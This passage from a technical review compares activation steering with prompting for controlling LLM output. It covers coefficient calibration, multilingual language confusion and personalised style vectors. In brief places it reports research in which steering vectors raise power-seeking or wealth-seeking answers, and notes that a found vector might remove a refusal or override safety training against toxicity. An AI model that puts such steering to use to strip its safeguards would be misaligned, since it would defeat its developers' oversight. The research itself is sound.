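| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to the steered part and removes 0.11 from the original part. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.18 and removes 0.26. The original part carries the information the model has computed about the article and the sentence so far, so increases at higher settings add less of the attribute and lose more of the content. Each damaged token also becomes part of the input for later tokens, so errors can build up.

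This explains why the curve flattens. Expression then falls because most attributes need readable text to show up. At high coefficients, Braun and colleagues saw the model invent details that suited the vector. At even higher ones, it repeated words associated with the vector, and a summary that just repeats one word isn't simple or cheerful. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger steering generally raised the concept score but eventually lowered instruction following and fluency, so the combined score peaked at moderate strengths. The rise and fall in trait expression that Bas and Novak found also fits this explanation.

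Some steering vectors have almost no usable range of coefficients. On Llama 8B, Braun and colleagues' toxicity vector had little effect below a coefficient of 2, and by then the text was already breaking down. They suggest that safety training counteracts the vector until it is strong enough to disrupt the model. A developer who wanted "slightly toxic" text, say to test a content filter, would find no coefficient that produces it.

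Raising the coefficient also doesn't help if the vector can't produce the target. In SteerEval, Xu and colleagues' benchmark, difference-in-means steering did well on broad targets but almost never produced an exact expression. RePS, which trains the vector, only partly fixed this. Averaged over language features, personality and sentiment on Gemma-2-9B, it scored 3.02 out of 4 for a broad target, 2.72 when the model had to express it in a particular manner and 1.92 when it had to use an exact expression. A plain prompt scored 2.96, 3.21 and 3.12. Xu and colleagues had already searched for the best strength on separate examples, and they found that the concept score for exact expressions often stayed low even at strengths that damaged the text. A coefficient may therefore be a good way to control how enthusiastic the text is, but not how often the model uses a specific word.

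### Setting two attributes at once

Prompting works noticeably worse when it has to set two amounts. Labroo and colleagues paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They varied one attribute while holding the other at a fixed level, then repeated the test with the other's level chosen at random for every answer. The table gives rank correlations for some of the larger drops.

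| Target and task | Model | Alone | Second attribute fixed | Second attribute random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, structured data | Llama-11B | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Humour, structured data | Gemma-12B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Clarity, stories | Gemma-12B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Politeness, structured data | Gemma-12B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The drop with a fixed second attribute is more informative because all five answers have the same requested level of persuasiveness, so changes in that request can't disturb the order of their humour. Adding a second request is enough to make the first harder to follow. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the model. Qwen-14B's humour correlation in the same task fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 and 0.81. Asking for a funny draft and then for a more persuasive rewrite would also be a stronger prompting baseline than one request for both.

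Steering offers a simple recipe for two attributes, which is to add both vectors:

h′ = h + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

If the steering vectors u₁ and u₂ have length 1, adding them with coefficients α₁ and α₂ moves the activation along u₁ by α₁ + α₂(u₁ · u₂). With both coefficients at 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the vectors, it moves by 5.2 instead of 4, so the second coefficient also changes the strength of the first effect. The developer can prevent this by subtracting from u₂ its component along u₁, as Xenos and colleagues did with an unwanted topic. The combined push is still longer than either push alone (5.7 if both have length 4 and are at right angles), so the text will be damaged at lower coefficients.

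Braun and colleagues' results are encouraging on the first problem. Steering one attribute barely changed the others until the text began to break down, except that the toxicity vector also made summaries more negative. Their prompts were just as selective, however. Braun and colleagues left steering several attributes at once for future work, and Xu and colleagues tested only one concept at a time, so it remains unclear how well activation steering can control several at once.

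The closest evidence comes from scaling output probabilities. These are Zhang and colleagues' slopes, where 1 is ideal.

| Attributes set at once | Numbers in the prompt | Scaled probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.741 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.432 |

The numeric dial still does better with two and three attributes, though its slope, too, falls considerably with three. The rows use different mixtures of attributes, so some of the decline may occur because the attributes are harder, rather than because there are more of them.

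### Does a coefficient mean the same thing elsewhere?

A steering coefficient doesn't transfer between studies. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, answers turned to gibberish when the coefficient went beyond ±0.4, while Braun and colleagues' summaries were still fluent at 1. The two studies used different vectors, and the personality study added its vector at every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt. Agreeing on units, such as multiples of the gap between the average positive and negative example, wouldn't be enough to make coefficients comparable across studies.

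*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) in effect used such units. The researchers asked models to play 75 roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and subtracted the average activation for small-scale roles from the average for large-scale ones. By the paper's formula, a coefficient of 4 adds four times that difference to each activation. One set of questions was about policy, such as how to handle the mental health crisis, and the other invited local answers. A judge rated the answers from 1 (personal and local) to 5 (institutional and systemic).

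| Model and questions | −4 | 0 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, policy | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, local | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, policy | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, local | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |

The same setting of +4 raised the rating by between 0.08 and 1.17. Qwen's policy answers already scored close to 5, so they had little room to rise, but −4 hardly lowered them either. On Llama, −4 lowered the rating for policy questions by 1.40, but 42.5% of those answers degenerated, compared with none of Qwen's. A developer who tuned the coefficient on Qwen and reused it on Llama would have broken nearly half of the answers. The effect of an adverb also varies somewhat between models, as Labroo and colleagues' correlations show, but a badly calibrated "very" rarely makes the text degenerate.

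Several methods try to fix this by choosing the strength anew for each input or token. Braun and colleagues tested a simple version, which computes how far the activation has already moved towards the attribute:

position = (h − m₋) · (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖²

Here m₋ and m₊ are the average activations for negative and positive examples. The position is 0 at the negative average and 1 at the positive one, and the method skips steering at any token whose position exceeds 1. In the first section's example, m₋ = (1, 1) and m₊ = (4, 5). The activation (2, 1) has a position of 0.12, so the method steers it, while (5, 5) has a position of 1.12 and is left unchanged. On Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the effect, especially for readability. The method limits steering at the strongest settings but doesn't make the steps between lower settings more even.

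Other rules adjust the strength continuously. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected numbers in the activation instead of adding a constant, so larger values move further. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes Dynamic Activation Composition, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial push and steers weakly if they barely differ. Adaptive Activation Steering pushes harder when a probe detects less of the attribute. The developer must still calibrate an overall strength or similar constants for all three. Researchers have also trained models to set a coefficient for each token by imitating a prompt.

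The developer can also make the strength fade as the answer grows, for example by setting it to c₀e^(−t/τ) at token t, where c₀ is the starting strength and τ controls how quickly it fades. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Scalena and colleagues improved control this way without losing quality. Fading should limit the build-up of errors, but the developer still has to find which starting strength produces "slightly formal".

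A more direct approach is to fix where the activation ends up instead of how far it moves. The COAST method sets a target cosine similarity between the activation and the steering vector. A uniform push can overshoot its target. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the activation's distance from its target on Qwen3.6-27B grew steadily with the coefficient, to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. Two variants with more controlled shifts kept that distance below about 15 for honesty and near zero for compassion.

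Even so, a fixed position inside the model doesn't produce a fixed amount in the text, because the effect varies by model and question. To get dependable amounts, a developer has to measure a calibration curve for each model and kind of request, then look up the setting that gives the desired rating. A developer can do the same with words by rating the output of twenty phrases, from "barely formal" to "extremely formal", and picking the phrase whose rating is closest to the target. If the target falls between two neighbouring phrases, using the weaker phrase and steering with a small coefficient could fill the gap.

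## Can steering keep a multilingual model in the right language?

A multilingual model doesn't always answer in the language the user wants. It may write the whole answer in another language, switch partway through, or drop in a stray foreign word. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this language confusion. An output language is an easier target than a level of formality, because steering somewhat too strongly still produces the right language as long as the text stays readable. The uneven effect of steering coefficients therefore matters less here.

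### How often models use the wrong language

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark, which has 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one language and implicitly expects a reply in the same language. In the 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, the user asks in English for an answer in another language.

The benchmark has two main measures. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language, according to the language-identification program fastText. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing responses that contain no stray word. For languages such as Arabic or Japanese, a stray word is an English one, and for languages in the Latin script, it is any word with a character from another script. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a line in the wrong language, and 4 of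 the other 80 contain a stray word. The line-level pass rate is 80% and the word-level pass rate is 76 ÷ 80, or 95%.

These are some of the line-level pass rates from 2024, in per cent.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ (updated version) | 99.3 | 95.4 |

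The two Llama models are the same size, so most of the jump between them is probably due to differences in training. Responses were at most 100 tokens long, so the figures don't capture any switch of language later in a longer answer.

By 2025, the clearest failures to answer in the right language came from non-English prompts. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a language other than the prompt's. It complied 91.0% of the time when the request was in English, but only 33.1% of the time on a different set of questions in German, Chinese, Swahili and other languages. Work on the problem continued in 2026 with *TLPO*, which proposes a training method to reduce language confusion, and *Qwen-Scope*, which studies unexpected switches into Chinese, Russian and Korean. But the models in the steering experiments below all date from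 2024 and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so those results don't show how often the largest current models fail.

Pass rates from different papers may not be comparable. Sterz and colleagues describe the line-level rate as a share of lines instead of responses, and *TLPO* counts words, while the original word-level rate is based on responses. If ten responses each have ten lines, one of them wrong, 0% of the responses and 90% of the lines are correct.

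### Why language suits steering

A model seems to work out much of its answer before selecting a language to write it in. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) converted the activations at each layer of Llama-3-8B into next-token predictions for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the ten most likely predictions for all four languages. Tokens in the right language overtook them in the last few layers when the model answered in that language, but not when it was about to switch to English.

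A single wrong token can determine the language of the rest of an answer. Nie and colleagues found the token where each confused answer first switched language and replaced it with the one a multilingual version of the same model would have produced. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. Van Deventer and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the opening words of a model's reasoning.

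Late layers also represent languages in a simple way. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering between languages, reports that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the language of a text with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onwards. The average activations for different languages differed most in direction in layers 22 to 32.

This makes language a good target for adding a vector. If the content of an answer and its language are largely separate in late layers, the vector can change the language without changing much else. The same vector also suits every token, as it did for the lowercase rule but not for the closing sentence. Good contrast pairs are easy to find too, because a sentence and its translation differ in little except their language. Most researchers can't find pairs this good for a tone or a personality trait.

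### Average language vectors

ReCoVeR, the method of Sterz and colleagues, begins with FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into 200 languages. For each language L and each layer, it computes the average activation v_L. The average of these vectors over all languages, c, should represent what the sentences share, namely their content. Subtracting it leaves a vector for the language itself:

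r_L = v_L − c

For a monolingual request, the method adds r_L, scaled to length α. For a cross-lingual one, it moves towards the requested language and away from the language of the prompt:

h′ = h + α (r_target − r_source) / ‖r_target − r_source‖

Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for German, (1, 5) for French and (1, 0) for English. Their mean is c = (2, 2), so r is (2, −1) for German and (−1, 3) for French. To get a German answer to a French question, the method computes (2, −1) − (−1, 3) = (3, −4) and scales it to length 1, giving (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting the French average from the German one also gives (3, −4), because c cancels out. For cross-lingual requests, ReCoVeR therefore uses an ordinary difference in means, applied at every layer.

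Steering away from the prompt's language is important. LSI, an earlier steering method, uses vectors designed to counter a model's tendency towards English. But when prompts are in other languages, the model tends towards the prompt's language instead, and LSI raised Llama's success rate only from 33.1% without steering to 33.4%.

In the table below, every prompt names the language it wants. The figures are the percentage of output in that language.

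| Model | English prompt | English prompt, 5 examples | English prompt, vector | Other prompts | Other prompts, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 | 94.3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 58.0 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 | 76.1 | 94.5 | 35.7 | 76.1 |

For cross-lingual requests, adding the vector worked better than either the plain instruction or five worked examples on all three models. Sterz and colleagues chose the vector's strength on separate prompts, so the comparison is fairer than many in earlier sections. The gains were very large when the prompts were in other languages. For example, when asked to summarise Spanish articles in French, Llama never wrote in French without the vector and always did with it.

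In these tests, the vector supplements an instruction. The vector was also tested without the instruction, so that it alone indicated the language. On Llama and Gemma, this worked better than naming the language without steering, though Gemma needed twice the usual steering strength.

Models already answer most monolingual requests in the right language, so steering has little to correct. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, the vector changed Llama's success rate on these requests from 98.7% to 99.1%, Qwen's from 98.3% to 97.7% and Gemma's from 88.4% to 87.8%. Gemma improved, to 98.1%, only with a trained version of the method, which learns a small extra adjustment from 4,400 translated conversations and is close to light fine-tuning.

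### Does the answer survive the switch?

Sterz and colleagues report that their steering method keeps or improves the quality of answers. Users who can read only the requested language are better off with steering. On questions in languages other than English, the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language rose from 16.6% to 25.4% on Llama, from 27.8% to 32.1% on Qwen and from 17.9% to 27.4% on Gemma.

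But the vector seems to damage some answers. Without it, about half of Llama's output in the right language was correct (16.6 out of 33.1), compared with 27% with it (25.4 out of 93.7). Some of this drop could come from harder questions, since steering makes the model switch language where it otherwise wouldn't. The results for answers in English suggest this isn't the whole explanation. With the plain vector, 98.7% of Llama's output was in English and 34.9% of answers were correct. With the trained version, only 79.5% was in English, yet 53.1% of answers were correct.

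On translated versions of the MMLU knowledge test, steering changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence about written answers, because the model only had to output an option's letter. Steering can also do milder damage, such as making the writing clumsy. In one example from the paper, the model was asked in German to name, in French, the star nearest to Earth. The steered model correctly named the Sun, but in clumsy French. The unsteered model answered in German with Proxima Centauri.

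### When asking for the language works better

*CLaS-Bench* uses 70 open-ended questions, such as how to cope with stress, each translated into 32 languages. For every version of a question, a method has to get the model to answer in each target language. FastText checks the answer's language, and Qwen3-8B judges its relevance and coherence. Gurgurov and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors from ordinary web text and applied them at one layer, without mentioning the language in the prompt. They compared this with two prompted instructions, one in English ("Respond in German") and one in the target language ("Antworte auf Deutsch").

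| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right language | Llama-3.1-8B: relevance | Aya-Expanse-8B: right language | Aya-Expanse-8B: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 82.1 |

On Llama, the vector's combined score, a harmonic mean of the two measures, is 84.5, well above the instructions' 67.7 and 67.3. On Aya, a model built for multilingual use, the instructions score higher, with 90.2 and 88.9 to the vector's 83.1. At least one instruction beats the vector in 30 of the 32 languages. The exceptions are English, where all the scores are above 93, and Tibetan, where all are below 17.

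The advantage of steering therefore depends on whether the model has learned to obey a request for a language. When Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama to respond in English, only 3.7% of its answers were in English. The one question in 32 that was already in English accounts for 3.1 points of that, so Llama almost never switched languages. Sterz and colleagues also found this weakness in Llama, but Qwen and Gemma wrote English over 94% of the time when asked. Steering corrects a fault specific to some models, which better training can also correct.

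The comparison on Llama favours steering in one respect, because Gurgurov and colleagues report each steering method at its best-scoring layer and strength, while each instruction was a single short sentence at the end of the question. Which instruction wording works better depends on the language. For Korean, the English instruction scored 42.7 and the Korean one 66.4, while for Danish, the English instruction scored 80.6 and the Danish one 47.7. Choosing the better wording for each language would score about 6 points higher on average than always using English, which still leaves the vector well ahead.

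A stronger alternative would be to translate the question into English before asking for an answer in the target language. In tests by Sterz and colleagues, Llama answered in the requested language 91% of the time when the request was in English. Translating adds a step and may introduce errors, but it could remove most of steering's advantage. Another option is to begin the answer with a few words in the target language, which might work for the same reason as replacing the first wrong token.

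### Languages with little training data

Steering does not outperform prompting in several languages for which the model had less training text. The table shows combined scores on Llama, with scores for the better of the two instructions in the second column.

| Language | Instruction | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 |
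| Kazakh | 63.7 | 42.1 |
| Tibetan | 38.2 | 8.5 |

The English instruction produced Maltese 94.8% of the time, compared with only 8.7% for the vector. The instruction also did better in Slovak, by 83.5 to 77.7, but worse in the other 26 languages. It produced Maltese and Swahili (95.8%) far more reliably than Korean (27.7%) or Japanese (32.4%). These results contradict Gurgurov and colleagues' suggestion that models ignore language instructions particularly in lower-resource languages.

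A possible reason is that the average activation on Maltese text reflects how the model processes Maltese input, which may differ from how it generates Maltese output. With little training data, the two processes could be less closely linked than in French. The steering strength may also be wrong for these languages, because Gurgurov and colleagues used the same layer and coefficient for all 32.

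ReCoVeR does better here, though it also keeps the instruction in the prompt. It raised the share of Llama's output that was in Swahili from 38.6% to 72.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1% in Swahili and from 16.2% to 13.7% in Basque. On Qwen and Gemma, the share of correct answers rose in both languages but never exceeded 19%. A vector can make a model write more in a language it barely knows without making the answers useful.

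### Neurons and features

Language vectors change the whole activation, but some methods act on smaller parts. A neuron is a single unit in a layer's feed-forward network, and some neurons are active mainly in one language or a few related ones. The neuron method in *CLaS-Bench* measures how often each neuron is active in 10 million tokens of each language, then selects those active mainly in a few languages. To steer, it activates the neurons for the target language and can also switch off those for other languages. In the table above, this method scored close to the difference in means on Llama. On Aya, it produced the right language more often than the difference in means did, but the answers were less relevant.

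Nie and colleagues switched off neurons that cause confusion in Llama-3-8B, which often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the wrong-language token at the point of the switch:

importance = log p(token | with the neuron) − log p(token | without it)

They did the same for a version of the model with multilingual training, picked the 100 neurons whose importance fell most between the two, and set them to zero in the original model. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. The gains ranged from 15 percentage points in Spanish, which started at 77%, to 66 in Hindi, which started at 16%. Selecting the neurons that were most often important had no effect, which suggests that many of them have general functions that have little to do with language.

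Side effects were small, with accuracy falling from 46.4% to 44.9% on a test of logical inference between sentences and from 98.4% to 98.2% on sentiment classification. But the paper's claim that editing neurons matches multilingual training for most languages looks generous, since the trained model scored about 98%. Choosing which neurons to edit also requires that trained model, and a developer who has it could use it instead. Nie and colleagues didn't compare their method with an instruction to answer in the prompt's language, so their result doesn't show that steering beats prompting.

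Sparse autoencoder features give mixed results. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering Llama with them had a combined score of 42.3, half the score for the difference in means and well below the score for the instructions. The score was 85.4 for Chinese but only 11.3 for Vietnamese. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may reconstruct activations imperfectly or may not have seen enough text in some languages. *Qwen-Scope* uses such features for a narrower problem. It ablates a Chinese feature to keep stray Chinese out of answers.

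### Base models

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result for features in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, using the base model Gemma-2-9B. They looked for the features that differed most between 1,000 English sentences and their translations. They then gave the model 500 English openings, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", and raised a single feature at one layer. For comparison, they gave the instruction-tuned version the same openings preceded by "Please generate in [Language]", because a base model isn't trained to follow such a request.

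| Language | Steered: right language (%) | Prompted: right language (%) | Steered: similarity | Prompted: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8 | 35.6 | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8 | 59.8 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8 | 78.6 | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2 | 62.6 | 0.395 | 0.477 |

Similarity measures how close the output's meaning is to the English opening, and is zero if the output is in the wrong language. If this rule also applied to the prompted outputs, then among outputs in the right language, average similarity was 0.74 to 0.78 with prompting and 0.46 to 0.52 with steering. A model that only translated the opening would score very highly, so this doesn't prove that prompting gave better text. For scale, Chou and colleagues found a similarity of 0.456 between two English outputs that the unsteered model wrote from the same opening.

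The experiment shows that steering one feature can make a base model switch to another language, but it compares two different models as well as two methods. A fair test would prompt the base model in a way that suits it, such as with a few examples in the target language. Marchisio and colleagues found that base models are more prone to language confusion and that a few examples partly reduce it. It is still unknown whether steering works better than such examples on a base model.

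### The language of a chain of thought

Reasoning models can answer in the right language after thinking in another, so *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. Users who want to check the reasoning need to be able to read it.

Instructions often fail to keep a model reasoning in the right language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models told to reason in a given language still tended to use English, and sometimes Chinese. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), models given standard prompts reasoned in the user's language roughly 45% to 50% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language in tests by Kwon and colleagues.

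The researchers fixed most of this by beginning the model's reasoning with a sentence in the user's language that said it would think in that language. The match rate rose to well above 90% for models of every size. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a similar opening also helped, most of all in low-resource languages, where language vectors did worst on Llama.

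The steering experiments described above measured answers, so they provide no evidence that steering works better than this opening. They also don't show whether steering could avoid the opening's main drawback, which is lower accuracy when models reason in the user's language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, models were consistently more accurate when they reasoned in English, even when the question was in another language. If a model can't reason well in Thai, for example, a vector that makes it reason in Thai would probably reduce accuracy too. For users who only need to read the answer, it may be better to leave the reasoning in English and control only the language of the answer.

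## Can steering reach a target that is hard to describe in words?

Every target in the comparisons so far could be written into a prompt, even if the model then ignored it, but some targets can't be. A columnist's readers may recognise her style at once but be able to describe it only as "dry" and "a bit formal". Other targets are defined only by examples or ratings. If a user picks the better of two answers a hundred times, the target is whatever her choices have in common. A researcher may also find a direction inside a model that changes its output in a consistent way that nobody has named.

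Neither steering nor prompting needs a description of the target, because a steering vector is built from activations and a prompt can contain examples. To have an advantage here, a vector built from someone's texts has to work better than a prompt containing the same texts.

### Computing a vector from someone's writing

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, introduced a method called StyleVector. It starts with a user's past texts y and the requests x that they answered, such as headlines she wrote and the articles they were for. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers each request again, giving a generic text ŷ that should share the content of y but not its style. The style vector is the average difference between the two in the activation h of the last token:

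v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

The steering vector v is the difference in mean activations between the two sides of the contrast pairs. The method adds αv at one layer to every token that Llama-2-7B-chat generates. The table reports ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the words of the output match, in order, the text the user actually wrote. The prompt contains two of the user's past texts, which a search program chose for their similarity to the request.

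| Task | No personalisation | Prompt with two texts | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2060 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.1299 | 0.1256 | 0.1361 |
| Reviews | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1448 |
| News headlines | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0411 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1366 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2827 |

StyleVector scores highest on all six tasks, but the prompt is a weak baseline. The prompt contains two texts, while the vector uses the user's whole history, and on three tasks the prompt scores lower than no personalisation.

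It is also unclear how much of the vector is specific to the user. GPT-3.5 wrote all the generic texts, so the vector must include some of the general difference between human writing and GPT-3.5's, which would be much the same for every user. AxBench's training examples had a similar flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate real texts from generic ones at every layer, and they take this as evidence that the model encodes each user's style. But the classifier could succeed just by recognising GPT-3.5's writing. Steering with another user's vector would show how much of the gain comes from the user's own style.

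Their main example isn't hard to describe either. One user writes headlines such as "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". For an article about teenagers on the internet, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The tokens that best matched the vector included the colon, "for" and "What". An editor could describe this style in one instruction, such as "Use a colon and offer tips to parents".

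### A prompt with five of the user's texts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, compared methods more evenly on Llama-3-8B, giving each a history size of five. Their method, GLASS, adds two vectors at different layers. To build the first, it averages the activity of all sparse autoencoder features over the user's texts and converts the result back into an activation, so nobody has to know what any feature means. The second vector is specific to the kind of request. To build it, GLASS tries the user's past texts as examples in a prompt and keeps those that best help the model reproduce another of the user's texts. It then contrasts the user's real text with what the model writes after seeing examples from other users.

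Each cell below gives ROUGE-L, then a personalisation score from GPT-5. The LaMP tasks are short and the LongLaMP tasks are long.

| Method | LaMP-4 | LaMP-5 | LongLaMP-3 | LongLaMP-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 / 1.12 | 0.388 / 1.13 | 0.073 / 1.10 | 0.073 / 1.08 |
| Prompt, random texts | 0.105 / 1.16 | 0.138 / 1.27 | 0.061 / 1.16 | 0.075 / 1.20 |
| Prompt, similar texts | 0.113 / 1.29 | 0.194 / 1.47 | 0.066 / 1.31 | 0.079 / 1.49 |
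| StyleVector | 0.152 / 1.95 | 0.394 / 2.02 | 0.121 / 1.98 | 0.088 / 1.85 |
| GLASS | 0.164 / 2.09 | 0.430 / 2.16 | 0.129 / 2.13 | 0.095 / 1.99 |

Steering scores much higher than prompting on both the judge's score and word overlap, but something seems to have gone wrong with the prompts. On LaMP-5, adding five examples of the user's writing to the prompt cut the output's overlap with her real text from 0.388 to 0.138. Examples of the desired output shouldn't make a working prompt that much worse. Perhaps the model copied their content or went on to write more examples, and a clearer layout or a stronger model might fix either problem.

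GLASS also had better examples. It selected the user's texts by testing how well they worked in a prompt, whereas the prompting baselines used texts picked at random or by topic. The most important missing comparison is with a prompt containing the texts GLASS selected. Without it, these results show that a vector can capture some features of a user's writing, but not that it captures more than a good prompt would.

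### Computing a vector from preferences

When the data are choices between answers, researchers usually train the vector. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early method for this, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Cao, Zhang and colleagues had noticed a fault in vectors computed from multiple-choice questions. In one question, the user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secret. Llama-2-7B-chat advised against it even after the experimenters appended the answer "(A)", meaning yes, and added the vector for wealth-seeking. The activation at "(A)" evidently didn't represent what the model would write next.

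BiPO therefore trains on whole answers. Each example has a question q, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻, and training minimises

−log σ(dβ [log (p_dv(r⁺ | q) / p(r⁺ | q)) − log (p_dv(r⁻ | q) / p(r⁻ | q))])

Here p is the unsteered model's probability, p_dv is the probability with dv added, and β is a constant. At each training step, d is randomly set to +1 or −1. Suppose d and β are both 1, and the vector doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket is then log 4, its sigmoid σ is 0.8, and the loss is 0.22, down from 0.69 with no vector. When d is −1, the loss falls if subtracting the vector favours the rejected answer, so the trained vector works in both directions.

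Cao and colleagues used a method called BiPO to build steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat, and GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 4. Adding the power-seeking vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. For wealth-seeking, the average rose from 1.46 to 1.89 when the vector was added and fell to 1.25 when it was subtracted. BiPO had a wider range than the two other ways of building vectors they tested, but they didn't compare it with prompting in these tests. Although the paper's title mentions personalized steering, the targets were not any individual's tastes, and power-seeking is easy to describe in words.

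In the closest available comparison, Xu and colleagues gave Llama a few-shot prompt with three examples from the steering vector's training data, and the prompt beat the vector on broad personality targets. Those targets had names, however, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a target is hard to describe. A better test would train a vector on one person's choices, put the same pairs of chosen and rejected text into a prompt, and have that person pick between the outputs without knowing which method produced them.

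### Directions that nobody has named

One way to find unnamed directions is to search for vectors with large effects. The researcher picks a prompt, fixes the length R of the vector, and adjusts its direction to make the activation several layers later change as much as possible:

maximise ‖h_later(h + v) − h_later(h)‖, with ‖v‖ = R

The vector's length has to be fixed because any long enough vector changes the later activation a great deal. More vectors can be found by repeating the search in directions at right angles to those already found. The formula doesn't refer to text, so a vector it finds might switch the language, remove a refusal or produce gibberish. Someone has to generate text with each vector and read it to learn what the vector does.

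A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate directions at once. Training one requires no labels, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat its features as a set of linear probes with unknown labels. To steer with a feature, they clamp it, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value α. They split the activation into features, replace the feature's current activity z with α, convert back, and restore whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the conversion back is linear, everything else cancels:

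h′ = h + (α − z)w

where w is the feature's direction. With α = 200, a token on which the feature is silent gets 200w, and one on which its activity is already 150 gets only 50w. Nothing in the procedure depends on knowing what the feature does.

### Benchmarks that start from a description

AxBench can't test a direction that has no written description, because Wu and colleagues start with a description of each concept and a judge model scores answers against it. The prompted model receives that description, or a version of it, directly, while a difference in means is computed from examples based on it. A sparse autoencoder feature is at a greater disadvantage because its description is an automatically generated guess at what the feature represents. If the guess is wrong, the prompt still produces the described concept, but steering with the feature produces something else and scores zero.

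Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much of the features' poor performance was due to bad labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag. They dropped rare tags and features that showed no sign of affecting the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Then they clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B, choosing the strength separately for each one, and scored the answers with AxBench's method.

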